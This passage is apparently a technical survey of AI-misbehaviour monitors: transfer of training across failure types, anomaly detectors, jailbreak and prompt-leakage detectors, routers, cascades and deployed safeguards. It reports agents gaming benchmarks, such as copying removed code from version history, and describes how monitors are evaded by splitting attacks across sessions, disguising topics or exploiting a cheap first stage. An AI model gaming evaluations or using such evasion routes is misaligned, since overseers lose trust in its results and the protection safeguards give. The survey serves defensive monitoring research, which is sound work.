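*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by starting from the same model each time and changing only its training data. The paper tests whether training on misbehaviour that is easy to collect can prepare a monitor for kinds that are hard to collect. The easy kinds were insecure code, harmful answers to questions, and sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because of a cue such as a user saying they are certain of a different one. The hard kind, which the monitors never trained on, was specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the evaluation of its work instead of doing the task.

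The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Each entry shows the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught, followed by the share of benign cases it flagged.

| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophantic answers | Gaming, code | Gaming, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 40% | 83% / 40% | 40% / 5% | 57% / 47% | 63% / 13% |
| Insecure code | 100% / 3% | 66% / 26% | 29% / 9% | 10% / 1% | 44% / 0% |
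| Harmful answers | 64% / 25% | 85% / 14% | 28% / 0% | 56% / 19% | 65% / 2% |
| Sycophantic answers | 94% / 76% | 96% / 63% | 84% / 18% | 85% / 79% | 88% / 21% |
| All easy kinds | 100% / 1% | 87% / 12% | 81% / 10% | 22% / 1% | 58% / 1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly to gaming, because the monitor trained on all the easy kinds missed 78% of gaming in code, compared with 43% before training. They found the same pattern with a model half the size. Their figures are right, but miss rates alone make the result look worse than it is. Before training, the monitor flagged 57% of gaming in code and 47% of benign code, which is close to guessing. After training, it flagged 22% of the gaming and 0.7% of the benign code. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the untrained monitor would have caught only about 1% of gaming in code at that false-positive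 rate. For gaming in questions, the same comparison gives catch rates of about 18% before training and 58% after.

The monitor trained on harmful answers caught slightly more gaming in questions than the untrained monitor did, and its false alarms fell from 12.8% to 1.9%. This comparison shows, without any assumption about the scores, that examples of an obvious failure improved detection of a subtle one. Much of the apparent failure to transfer comes from a threshold that became too strict. An operator could lower it, but that would bring more false alarms, and catching 22% of gaming in code is still poor.

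The table also shows real interference. Training on insecure code made the monitor worse at detecting sycophantic answers, with fewer catches and more false alarms. After training on sycophantic answers, the monitor flagged far more of everything, and on insecure code the extra false alarms greatly outnumbered the extra catches.

The last row is the strongest evidence for pooling. The pooled monitor caught more harmful answers than the monitor trained only on them, and it raised fewer false alarms. On insecure code, it matched the specialist's recall with fewer false alarms. It caught slightly fewer sycophantic answers than the specialist, but with about half the false alarms. Adding other types did not clearly worsen detection of any type in the training data. However, these are single training runs, and all the easy types had plenty of examples, so the results don't show what happens when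 one type is rare.

### What predicts transfer

Data on one failure helps more with another when their subject matter is similar, as when data on cyber harm helped with agents, but category names are a poor guide to which failures are similar. Yang and colleagues put insecure code and harmful answers in the same category, safety and permission violations. Training a monitor on either one made it catch less of the other and raise fewer false alarms, with no sign that it got better at telling failures from harmless cases. Training on harmful answers transferred better to gaming in questions, which is in a different category but has a similar format.

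Training a monitor on some datasets can help or hurt it on another, even when all of them contain the same kind of failure. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which they define as satisfying an evaluation without completing the intended task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five collections of examples and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Training raised AUROC on five of the six, by between 0.005 and 0.239. The smallest gain was on a collection where the untrained model already scored 0.977. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

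The average still rose, from 0.859 to 0.895, so a builder who knew nothing about the next kind of reward hacking would have been right to train on the pool. But the monitor became much more confident in some of its remaining errors, and the average log loss more than doubled. A threshold chosen before such training may no longer work well afterwards, even if the monitor's ranking has improved. A version that reasoned before answering avoided the drop on School of Reward Hacks, though its gain of about 0.018 wasn't statistically significant.

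Differences in format can block transfer altogether. When Quan and colleagues trained the model on open-ended transcripts, its AUROC reached 0.997 on other open-ended transcripts but fell from 0.587 to 0.445 on multiple-choice questions. Training on multiple-choice questions raised the AUROC for that format to 0.999 but lowered it from 0.783 to 0.492 on open-ended transcripts. All the sycophancy examples were multiple choice, so the subject changed along with the format, and format may not explain all of the decline.

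Pham and colleagues isolate the effect of format better because their training set repeats the same cases in several formats. In the original guard model, a case's nearest neighbor among the internal representations was another version of the same case only 3% of the time. After training that pulled the versions together, the figure was 43%. Removing agent transcripts from the training mix hurt performance on new formats more than removing ordinary prompts or conversations did. A builder can therefore create some of the similarity that transfer depends on, at least when the harm is the same and only the format differs.

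The amount of target data should matter too, because a failure type with plenty of its own examples has less to gain from data on related types. None of these experiments varied the number of target examples while holding the related data fixed, so they don't show when pooling stops helping.

That gap makes the results on agents hard to reconcile. Mo and colleagues' guard specialized in agent safety clearly beat a single guard, while Martin and Roger's agent monitor kept improving with related data. The two studies had similar numbers of agent examples (roughly 2,600 and 3,000), so scarcity probably doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Mo and colleagues' single guard had to choose among 15 categories, many of them having little to do with agents, whereas Martin and Roger added data on one closely related type of failure and asked about each type separately. The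 deception probes fit this pattern, since they did worst on the kind of lie that least resembled the others.

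## Failures that belong to no known type

Similarity to known failures matters most for kinds of failure that nobody has listed. New kinds keep appearing after a monitor goes into use, and neither a pooled monitor nor a set of typed monitors has a built-in way to catch them.

In the earlier Gaussian example, two typed monitors, each with half of a 1% false-alarm budget, caught 67% of type A and type B failures. Suppose a new type C failure raises a third measurement by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other two alone. Neither monitor uses the third measurement, so together they flag type C failures only as often as harmless cases, 1% of the time. The ideal pooled monitor does no better, because its weights cover only A and B. A router would have no correct place to send the new failure.

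A monitor could instead learn what harmless cases look like and flag anything far from them. If it adds up the squares of the three measurements and flags any case whose total is higher than those of 99% of harmless cases, it catches 48% of each type, including C. That is 19 percentage points lower than before for the known types and 47 higher for the unknown one. But real monitors use many more measurements. With 100, the same rule catches only about 5% of each type, because noise in the other 99 hides the shift.

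### Learning what normal looks like

Deep SVDD is a well-known detector that learns from normal data alone. It trains a neural network $\phi$ to map normal examples close to a fixed point $c$ by minimising $\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2$ (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024, *Reimagining Anomalies*). The anomaly score is the distance from $c$. The objective doesn't reward mapping other examples close to $c$, so they should land further out.

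These detectors also miss some cases, because each is built on an assumption about what makes a case unusual. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) describes several such assumptions, for example that an anomaly lies in a sparse region or that a model of normal data reconstructs it poorly. It also cites ADBench, in which Han and colleagues compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. No unsupervised algorithm was statistically better than the rest, and results depended on how well an algorithm's assumptions matched the type of anomaly.

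A detector can learn from labelled anomalies which differences matter. The hypersphere classifier, a modified Deep SVDD, pulls normal examples towards a centre. It pushes labelled anomalies away by adding a penalty of $-\ln(1-e^{-h})$ for each one, where $h$ grows with its distance from the centre. But the network may learn only the differences that those particular anomalies show.

### What one labelled class does to the others

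Ye and colleagues measured this risk in 2021 on data about misuse of cellular radio spectrum. Each example records a signal across 128 frequencies and 125 time steps. The data included two narrowband and two wideband attacks. The researchers trained Deep SVDD on 20,000 normal examples, then trained a supervised version, Deep SAD, with 2,000 examples of one attack added. They set every threshold to flag 5% of normal data. The table gives the share of each attack's examples that the detectors caught.

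| Attack | Normal data only | One narrowband attack added | One wideband attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% (trained on) | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99% | 50% | 100% (trained on) |

Adding narrowband examples fixed one blind spot and opened another. Adding wideband examples changed almost nothing.

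Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. The narrowband attack was about seven times closer to normal data than the wideband one, so the network had to change its scores a lot to separate it. Training did not require wideband attacks to stay far from the centre during that change. They were already far away, and the hypersphere classifier's penalty falls from 2.35 at $h=0.1$ to 0.007 at $h=5$, so distant anomalies barely affect its training. That classifier showed the same pattern on the spectrum data.

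For anyone building a monitor, the most useful failures to label are the subtle ones that an anomaly detector would miss, but these are also the most likely to distort it.

The damage depends on the detector, however. A second test used pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class and shirts as the labelled anomaly. Deep SVDD, which doesn't use the labels, caught 92% of boots, while Deep SAD, which does, caught only 29%. An autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs poorly, caught 98% of boots without the labels, and its supervised versions still caught 90%.

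Adding a second labelled class recovered much of the loss. When a tenth of the labelled anomalies were sneakers and the rest shirts, Deep SAD caught 87% of boots and 84% of sandals, compared with 29% and 26% after training on shirts alone. It also caught every sneaker, so 10% was enough for the detector to learn that type and detect similar footwear. Trousers resembled neither labelled class, and Deep SAD caught between 5% and 10% of them in all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

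### Training for unknown classes

Researchers call this problem open-set supervised anomaly detection. The detector trains on many normal examples and a few anomalies from known classes, and the test includes classes it has never seen. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that earlier detectors generalised poorly because they treated all labelled anomalies as samples from one distribution. Their method, AHL, simulates several distributions instead:

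1. Sort the normal images into three clusters.
2. Build seven datasets that combine different normal clusters with randomly chosen labelled anomalies and artificial ones, made by altering images.
3. Train a base model on part of each dataset, holding back a different normal cluster and, where possible, different anomalies.
4. Use the errors on the held-back parts to update one final model.

The result is still a single pooled model, but its training has repeatedly tested it on anomalies that the base models had not seen.

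AHL improved detection modestly. In the hardest test, all ten labelled anomalies came from one class, and the detector had to find anomalies from the other classes. On the four datasets also used in an easier test, adding AHL to an earlier method raised the average AUROC from 0.758 to 0.778. In the easier test, where the ten labelled anomalies came from randomly chosen classes, AHL averaged 0.878 on those datasets. The test sets differ slightly, but spreading ten labels over more classes seems to have helped about five times as much as adding AHL.

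Zhu and colleagues also report that AHL beats detectors trained only on normal images, but that comparison uses the version with randomly chosen classes, so it is weak evidence about unseen ones. When AHL's examples came from one class, it scored lower than PatchCore, a normal-only detector, on three of the four datasets (0.747 against 0.783, 0.788 against 0.916, and 0.721 against 0.809). On the fourth, a set of medical images, AHL scored 0.854 and PatchCore did no better than guessing. Which approach handles unknown anomalies better therefore depends heavily on the data.

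Later work has kept finding a gap between seen and unseen classes. On one time-series dataset in *IMPACT* (2026), the paper's new method had an AUROC of 0.996 on seen anomalies and 0.755 on unseen ones. A rival supervised detector scored 0.97 and 0.61. Another rival, MOSAD, scored 0.745 on unseen anomalies but did little better than guessing on seen ones, so most of the new method's advantage over MOSAD was on seen anomalies.

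Training records can make the gap worse. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that archives of past failures contain too many severe, easily recognised cases and leave out slow or subtle ones. In one of its examples, a supervised detector missed a sensor's downward drift because none of the failures in its training period had involved one.

Several recent designs therefore combine a model of normal data with artificial anomalies. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) does this for graph data, arguing that a detector trained on one anomaly class can recognise another only as a departure from normality. In video research, by contrast, large pretrained models that need no anomaly training, or that follow instructions, are gradually replacing open-set methods, according to *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025).

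A test on data from the ATLAS particle detector gives an idea of how much artificial failures can help. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a defect detector trained on a catalogue of known defects found 17.9% of unseen defect types at a 1% false-positive rate, while a simple scan found 24.5%. Replacing half of the synthetic training defects with generic ones raised the detector's figure to 33.8%. A detector trained only on the generic defects found 35.7% of all defects, so the catalogue added little for unfamiliar types. However, the generic defects covered the same broad mechanisms as the catalogue. The unseen types were new patterns, and a defect with a new mechanism could be harder to find.

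### Holding out a family of attacks

Developers can estimate how a jailbreak detector will handle new attacks by removing one family from training and testing on it. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with a small language model, BERT, that they fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When every type was in the training data, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. With each of five types held out in turn, the results were:

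| Held-out type | Recall |
|---|---|
| Telling the model it is a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
| Asking it to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The first three types all claim special privileges, so when Hawkins and colleagues removed one from the training data, two similar types remained. Ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral choice, differed most from the other types and were the hardest to catch. Their AUROC was still 0.99, so most of the extra misses scored just below the threshold.

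The drop is small, and the evidence for it is weak. People had labelled only ten ethical appeals, and classifiers that were right a little over 80% of the time labelled the remaining jailbreaks. Some prompts of the "unseen" type may therefore have stayed in the training data under another label. Hawkins and colleagues also left out attacks made of random characters or written in other languages. People wrote all the jailbreaks, and many shared words such as "OpenAI" and "DAN", the name of a popular role-play jailbreak. On the broader range of attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues used, even the best probe, trained without any of the tested families, caught fewer than half of them at a 1% budget.

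*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even better result for attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, often by sending many variations of a request. The researchers trained a classifier on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, repeating this with each family as the one left out. On average, the classifier caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, and it raised no false alarms.

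The classifier's input explains much of this. The system links each query to the most similar earlier one, if they are similar enough, and the classifier uses only the shape of the resulting network and the strength of its links, not the words of the queries. An attacker who keeps rewording a request creates a large, tightly connected network whatever tool wrote the queries. All four families therefore produced the pattern that the monitor measured, so holding one out of training removed almost no information about that pattern.

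The test was also easier than normal use, since it had equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. When Nayan and colleagues mixed the attack families into real conversations from WildChat, their full system caught 98% of attacks but flagged 3.4% of harmless queries. The network analysis needs at least 30 linked queries, and until then the system relies on a separate classifier that reads each query alone. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions and queries that vary in style could evade detection. An attack that succeeds with one carefully written question would be new in a way that their held-out families were not.

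A high score on a held-out family therefore depends as much on how similar the closest training family is as on how good the monitor is. Developers can make the test harder by holding out whole groups of related families, or by holding out the family least similar to the others in the way the monitor represents them.

### Noticing that an attack is new

A monitor that can't identify a new attack might still detect that something has changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats each attack method used against a given model as a source and tests whether any known source could explain a stream of attack prompts.

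Their detector, Persist-3, reads the model's activations. For each known source $k$, it calculates a p-value $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of that source's past prompts that were at least as far from its average as the new prompt $x$. It then averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average:

$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\ln p_k(x_r).$$

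The detector raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, which means that even the best-fitting known source is a poor match for the stream. A union rule would raise constant false alarms here, because a prompt from one known source looks foreign to all the others.

The researchers held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen source, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. The methods closest to a known source were the hardest to detect, with a correlation of 0.98 between the detection rate and the distance from the nearest known source.

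Ordinary detectors show the opposite pattern, doing best on attacks that resemble their training data, so each kind of monitor could catch attacks that the other misses. Qian and colleagues tested this with MTK, the jailbreak detector that missed many suffix attacks, and with Prompt Guard 2. Alone, MTK blocked 39.7% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and Prompt Guard 2 blocked 30.4%. Sending every prompt to stricter review after a novelty alarm raised those figures by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that the review always stops the harmful reply. Most of the attacks still got through, because an attack can be similar enough to a known source to avoid a novelty alarm but different enough to get past the detector.

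Every prompt in these streams was an attack. Ordinary prompts would probably fit no known attack source either, so an operator would first have to pick out suspicious users or sessions. Evidence from ten prompts also helps little if one successful attack can cause serious harm.

### Searching agent records without a list

People can also look for new failures after the fact. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps a reviewer find unusual behaviour in records of AI agents without defining misbehaviour in advance. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", and the tool places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights regions where one group of records has many more actions than the others. The groups might come from different models on the same tasks, or from one model on different tasks.

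The tool found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark. Agents were supposed to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers had removed, but the original was still in the project's version history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A monitor with a list of known failures could easily have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it described reading the version history as routine until they gave it a report describing the exploit.

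Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed misbehaviour within about four actions on average. Random sampling took between 6 and 91. But the misbehaviour wasn't extremely rare in these tests. It made up 1.1% of actions in the case where random sampling took 91. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour that appears in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The tool also loses its advantage when the misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and it can't tell misbehaviour from a harmless difference in style, so a person has to judge each cluster.

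Teaching the regular monitor about a failure that a reviewer has newly found can make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with the tool to the prompts of four language models acting as monitors. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini with extended reasoning. They suggest that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular forms of cheating and rely less on its own broader judgment. If so, a list of known failures can narrow what a prompted monitor detects, much as one labelled class did for Ye and colleagues' detectors, and builders should check that each addition doesn't reduce recall on failures outside the list.

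## Designs between one monitor and many

The effect of a new failure type on the rest of a monitor depends on whether the types share a label, parameters or a threshold. The table compares five common designs. A pass is one run of a model over a case, and passes account for most of the computation.

| Design | What the types share | Compute per case | Data for each type | Work when a new type appears |
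|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one output | Label, parameters, threshold | One pass | Examples, without type labels | Retrain, reset the threshold, retest every type |
| One model, an output and threshold per type | Parameters | One pass | Examples with type labels | Add an output, retrain, retest every type |
| One prompted model, a question per type | Parameters | One pass per question, partly shared | A definition, and examples for testing | Write and test a question |
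| Router with expert models | The router | The router plus the experts it picks | Enough to train an expert, plus routing labels | Train an expert, update the router |
| Separate monitors, union rule | The false-alarm budget | One pass per monitor | Enough to train a whole monitor | Train a monitor, divide the budget again |

### Costs and typical errors

A monitor with a single output takes the fewest resources and is the only design that doesn't need a list of failure types. Its typical error is to miss a particular type, because training on one label lets it learn shortcuts and its one threshold may sit just above a rare type's scores.

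Giving each failure type its own output adds almost no computation when the monitor runs. The types can still interfere with each other because they share parameters. The builder also has to set a threshold for each type using harmless cases. By Gao's formula, keeping one type's false-positive rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 harmless cases, though the same cases can be used for every type.

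For linear probes, this design is the same as having separate monitors. Each output has its own weights, and training doesn't change the activations they read, so the types can't interfere with each other. Probes also need very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A hundred of these probes, one for each type of failure, would need less than 1% as many operations as that classifier.

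A prompted model is the easiest design to extend. If the question comes after the transcript, the model can also process the transcript once and reuse that work for every question. The main danger is that a model fine-tuned on too few tasks may flag neighbouring harms or keep answering its old question. An operator can check for the second error by asking something unrelated to harm, such as which language the user is writing in. The exact wording of the question seems to matter less than the number of training tasks. Martin and Roger found that a trained model did equally well when the question was paraphrased, and when it had to answer "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0.

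Questions that share a model also share its weaknesses, so an instruction hidden in a transcript to fool the monitor could affect all the answers at once. But a fix for one task can also help with others. When Martin and Roger trained a model on cyber requests containing such instructions, it also resisted similar ones in agent transcripts.

Fully separate monitors avoid interference but need the most data, and each new one leaves the others a smaller share of the false-alarm budget. In the earlier Gaussian example, going from one monitor to two under a 1% budget lowers recall per monitor from 75% to 66%. Going from ten to eleven lowers it only from 46% to 45%, so an operator who already runs many monitors loses little recall on each by adding another.

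### Router recall times expert recall

A router can help only if it sends failures to the right expert. If the router sends a share $r$ of a type's failures to the matching expert, and that expert flags a share $e$ of the ones it receives, the system's recall on that type is $r \times e$.

Suppose a single monitor catches 70% of a rare type and an expert would catch 90%. If a router sends 95% of these cases to the expert, the system catches 86%. If the router sends only 60%, the system catches 54%, which is worse than the single monitor. The router has to send at least 78% for the system to catch more than the single monitor.

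If the builder tested the router and the expert separately, multiplying the two rates can mislead, because the parts may miss the same difficult cases or different ones. If the router finds 60% of all cases and the expert would flag 90% of all cases, the system could catch anywhere from 50% to 60%, and the builder would have to test the whole system to find the actual rate.

Rare types are especially at risk because the router is itself a pooled model, trained mostly on common types. The router's quality also matters a great deal. Mo and colleagues connected the same five experts to four standard routers, and macro F1 was between 49% and 59%. Their smallest single guard scored 63% without any experts.

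An operator can raise $r$ by sending uncertain cases to several experts. Using several experts also suits cases that belong to more than one type, which make up 35% of the unsafe cases in Mo and colleagues' benchmark. Sending every case to every expert gives the union rule, which takes the most compute.

Unlike a union, a router lets an expert use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms, because a harmless case raises a false alarm only if the router sends it to the expert and the expert then flags it. Suppose an expert may raise false alarms on 0.1% of all harmless cases, and the router sends it 5% of them. The expert can then flag 2% of the harmless cases it receives. If failures raise its score by 3 standard deviations, it catches 83% of those it receives, compared with 46% without a router. If the router sends it 90% of the failures, the system catches 75% of them.

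That calculation assumes that the harmless cases the router sends look ordinary to the expert. But the router is likely to send confusing ones, such as a biology student's questions about viruses, so the gain could be much smaller.

### Cascades and misses that nothing can recover

A cascade sorts cases by suspicion instead of type. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

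$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the cheap and expensive monitors, and $f$ is the share of harmless cases that the cheap one passes on. Harmful cases are too few to affect the total much.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two cascades that the AI company Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier one, a small language model screened all traffic, using about a third of the compute the second classifier would need, and passed on about 10%. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The later cascade replaced the small model with a linear probe that uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, so the total fell to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the later cascade flagged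 0.05% of queries.

The saving did not obviously weaken security. People hired to attack the later system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. Those numbers are too small to show that the later system is safer. At the earlier rate, attackers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The results also combine all four kinds of weapon, so the system could be weaker against one kind than against the others.

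A cascade's weakness is that the second monitor, which uses more compute, never checks cases the first one clears as safe. Suppose the first monitor sends 5.5% of harmless cases to the second. If a common type of failure raises the first monitor's score by 3 standard deviations, 92% of those failures are sent on. If a rare type raises the score by only 1 standard deviation, 27% are sent on. The cascade's recall on the rare type then can't exceed 27%, however good the second monitor is.

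Combining scores can make this worse. When the probe sends a case to the classifier, the later Anthropic system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's. A type of failure that the probe scores low is therefore less likely to reach the classifier, and less likely to be blocked if it does.

Cascades sometimes do slightly better than their more compute-intensive monitor alone. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, and the stage that used less compute screened out many more false alarms than real failures. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the benefit may disappear against a determined attacker, who only has to find prompts that the weaker model labels as safe.

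Because probes use little compute, a builder could improve detection of a rare type by running a typed probe beside the general one in the first stage. If the typed probe sends another 1% of harmless cases to the more compute-intensive classifier, that classifier's workload rises from 5.5% to at most 6.5% of traffic. If the rare type raises the typed probe's score by 3 standard deviations and the two probes miss cases independently, the share of the rare type that reaches the classifier rises from 27% to 82%. The extra cases use compute but cause no refusals unless the classifier also flags them.

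### Protecting the worst type inside one monitor

Builders who want to keep a single monitor can change its training objective, most simply by giving more weight to examples of the rare type. In the earlier two-type example, this greatly improved a linear probe's recall on the rare type but nearly halved its recall on the common one. Reweighting may do little for a large model that already fits every training example, because the loss on those examples is close to zero whatever the weight.

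Worst-group training lets the weights adjust during training. Instead of the average loss, this method minimises the loss of whichever type currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta).$$

It needs type labels, which a builder may not have. GEORGE, a method from 2020, tries to do without them. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe its steps:

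1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad labels.
2. Take the activations of its second-to-last layer, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster the examples within each broad class.
3. Treat the clusters as types, and train a new classifier to do as well as possible on the worst one.

The method relies on the first classifier having learned more than its labels required. If two subgroups had the same activations, the classifier would do equally well on both. So a gap in performance means their activations differ at least partly, and the larger the gap, the easier the subgroups are to separate.

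Across four image tasks, GEORGE used guessed subgroup labels and reduced the error rate on the worst subgroup by an average of 22%. Worst-group training with the true labels reduced it by 51%, more than twice as much. Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary clustering often missed rare subgroups even when they were well separated, so they had to divide the data into extra clusters and then discard the spurious ones.

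Sohoni and colleagues also distinguish imbalance from inherent hardness. In one of their theoretical examples, the accuracy of standard training on the rare group falls towards zero as the group gets rarer, while that of worst-group training approaches 100%. But when a type is inherently hard because it looks the same as harmless cases, worst-group training may keep concentrating on it without success and do worse on the other types. Faulty labels can cause the same problem.

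In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues later found that simple rebalancing does about as well as the best specialised methods and trains faster. They balanced the groups by discarding examples from the large ones or giving more weight to the small ones. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among finished models than for training them, so a builder with a limited labelling budget should label the validation set by type first.

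Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network often learns the neglected features anyway. They retrained only the last layer on a small balanced dataset, and this matched or beat more complicated methods. Retraining a last layer is much like training a probe, so builders can try it with little compute before training separate models.

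### What developers do now

Anthropic monitors each domain of harm separately but pools many failure types within each domain. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Some flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards were deliberately cautious at launch, triggering in under 5% of sessions and sometimes on harmless requests.

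Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the cyber monitor as a cascade. A probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, and a trained language model then helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. The developers weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible, so in effect they weighted it by harm instead of frequency.

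OpenAI used a similar arrangement for biology in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast first-stage model that determines only whether content relates to biology. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so a topic filter may flag rare kinds of misuse that a harm detector would miss. However, it is vulnerable to attacks that disguise the topic. In attacks on an older Anthropic system, people got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

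Separate domains are useful even if they don't improve detection. Anthropic offers approved users a version of each Fable model, called Mythos, with looser safeguards, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists separate application programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. The company can also adjust one domain at a time. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). With a single score and threshold, this change would have loosened the cyber safeguards too.

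Developers also add monitors in response to particular attacks. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Typed monitors allow this kind of quick update, but the 99% figure applies only to the known technique.

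Some failures get past any arrangement of labels, models and thresholds because no single conversation contains enough evidence. In tests of Fable 5.1, outside experts split cyberattacks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten sessions that used this approach ended in a working exploit. The monitor blocked requests that stated the real goal, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. To catch this, a monitor would have to connect requests across conversations, and it would still have no access to what the user did with the other model.

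### Testing each type

Whatever the design, the builder needs to know the whole system's recall on each type at the thresholds in use. Testing each type separately can reveal gaps, as in the system card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic measured the search for software vulnerabilities separately in source code, which defenders usually have, and in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to target. The safeguards on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, missed some of the harmful cases involving compiled programs.

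Catching every case in a small test is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses that type of failure. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. This falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A monitor that catches all 30 test cases could still miss up to about 10% of cases of that type, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses less than 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses.

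Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fully saturate its test of cyber harms, measured by recall combined across categories. This is weaker evidence for a rare category if few of the test examples belong to it. For example, a fifth of Mo and colleagues' data would contain about 14 cases of child abuse, and a classifier that caught all 14 could still have a true miss rate of 19%.

The formula also assumes independent cases. Three hundred requests built from one jailbreak template could pass or fail together, as the suffix attacks often did, so the results may be weak evidence about other templates. An operator who checks 15 types and wants 95% confidence in all the limits at once needs to use about $5.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

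Comparing two designs on the same cases takes fewer examples than measuring either one precisely, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. If one design catches six cases that the other misses, and misses none that the other catches, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, or 6% with five such cases.

### A choice for a severe type and a mild one

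Suppose, as in the earlier Gaussian example, that 1% of failures belong to a rare type with its own sign and the false-alarm budget is 1%. Two monitors, one for each type, could split that budget, with a tenth going to the rare type. Out of 10,000 failures, they would catch about 26 more rare ones than the ideal frequency-weighted monitor but miss about 120 more common ones.

If the rare type is requests for help with a biological weapon, one miss might do 100 times as much harm as a common miss. If a common miss counts as one unit of harm, the typed monitors, which give the rare type a tenth of the budget, prevent 2,600 more units from rare failures than the frequency-weighted monitor and 120 fewer from common ones, for a net gain of about 2,480. Giving the rare type half the budget catches 46 more rare failures than the frequency-weighted monitor and misses 820 more common ones, for a net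 gain of about 3,780. Half the budget is better than a tenth once a rare miss does about 35 times the harm of a common one.

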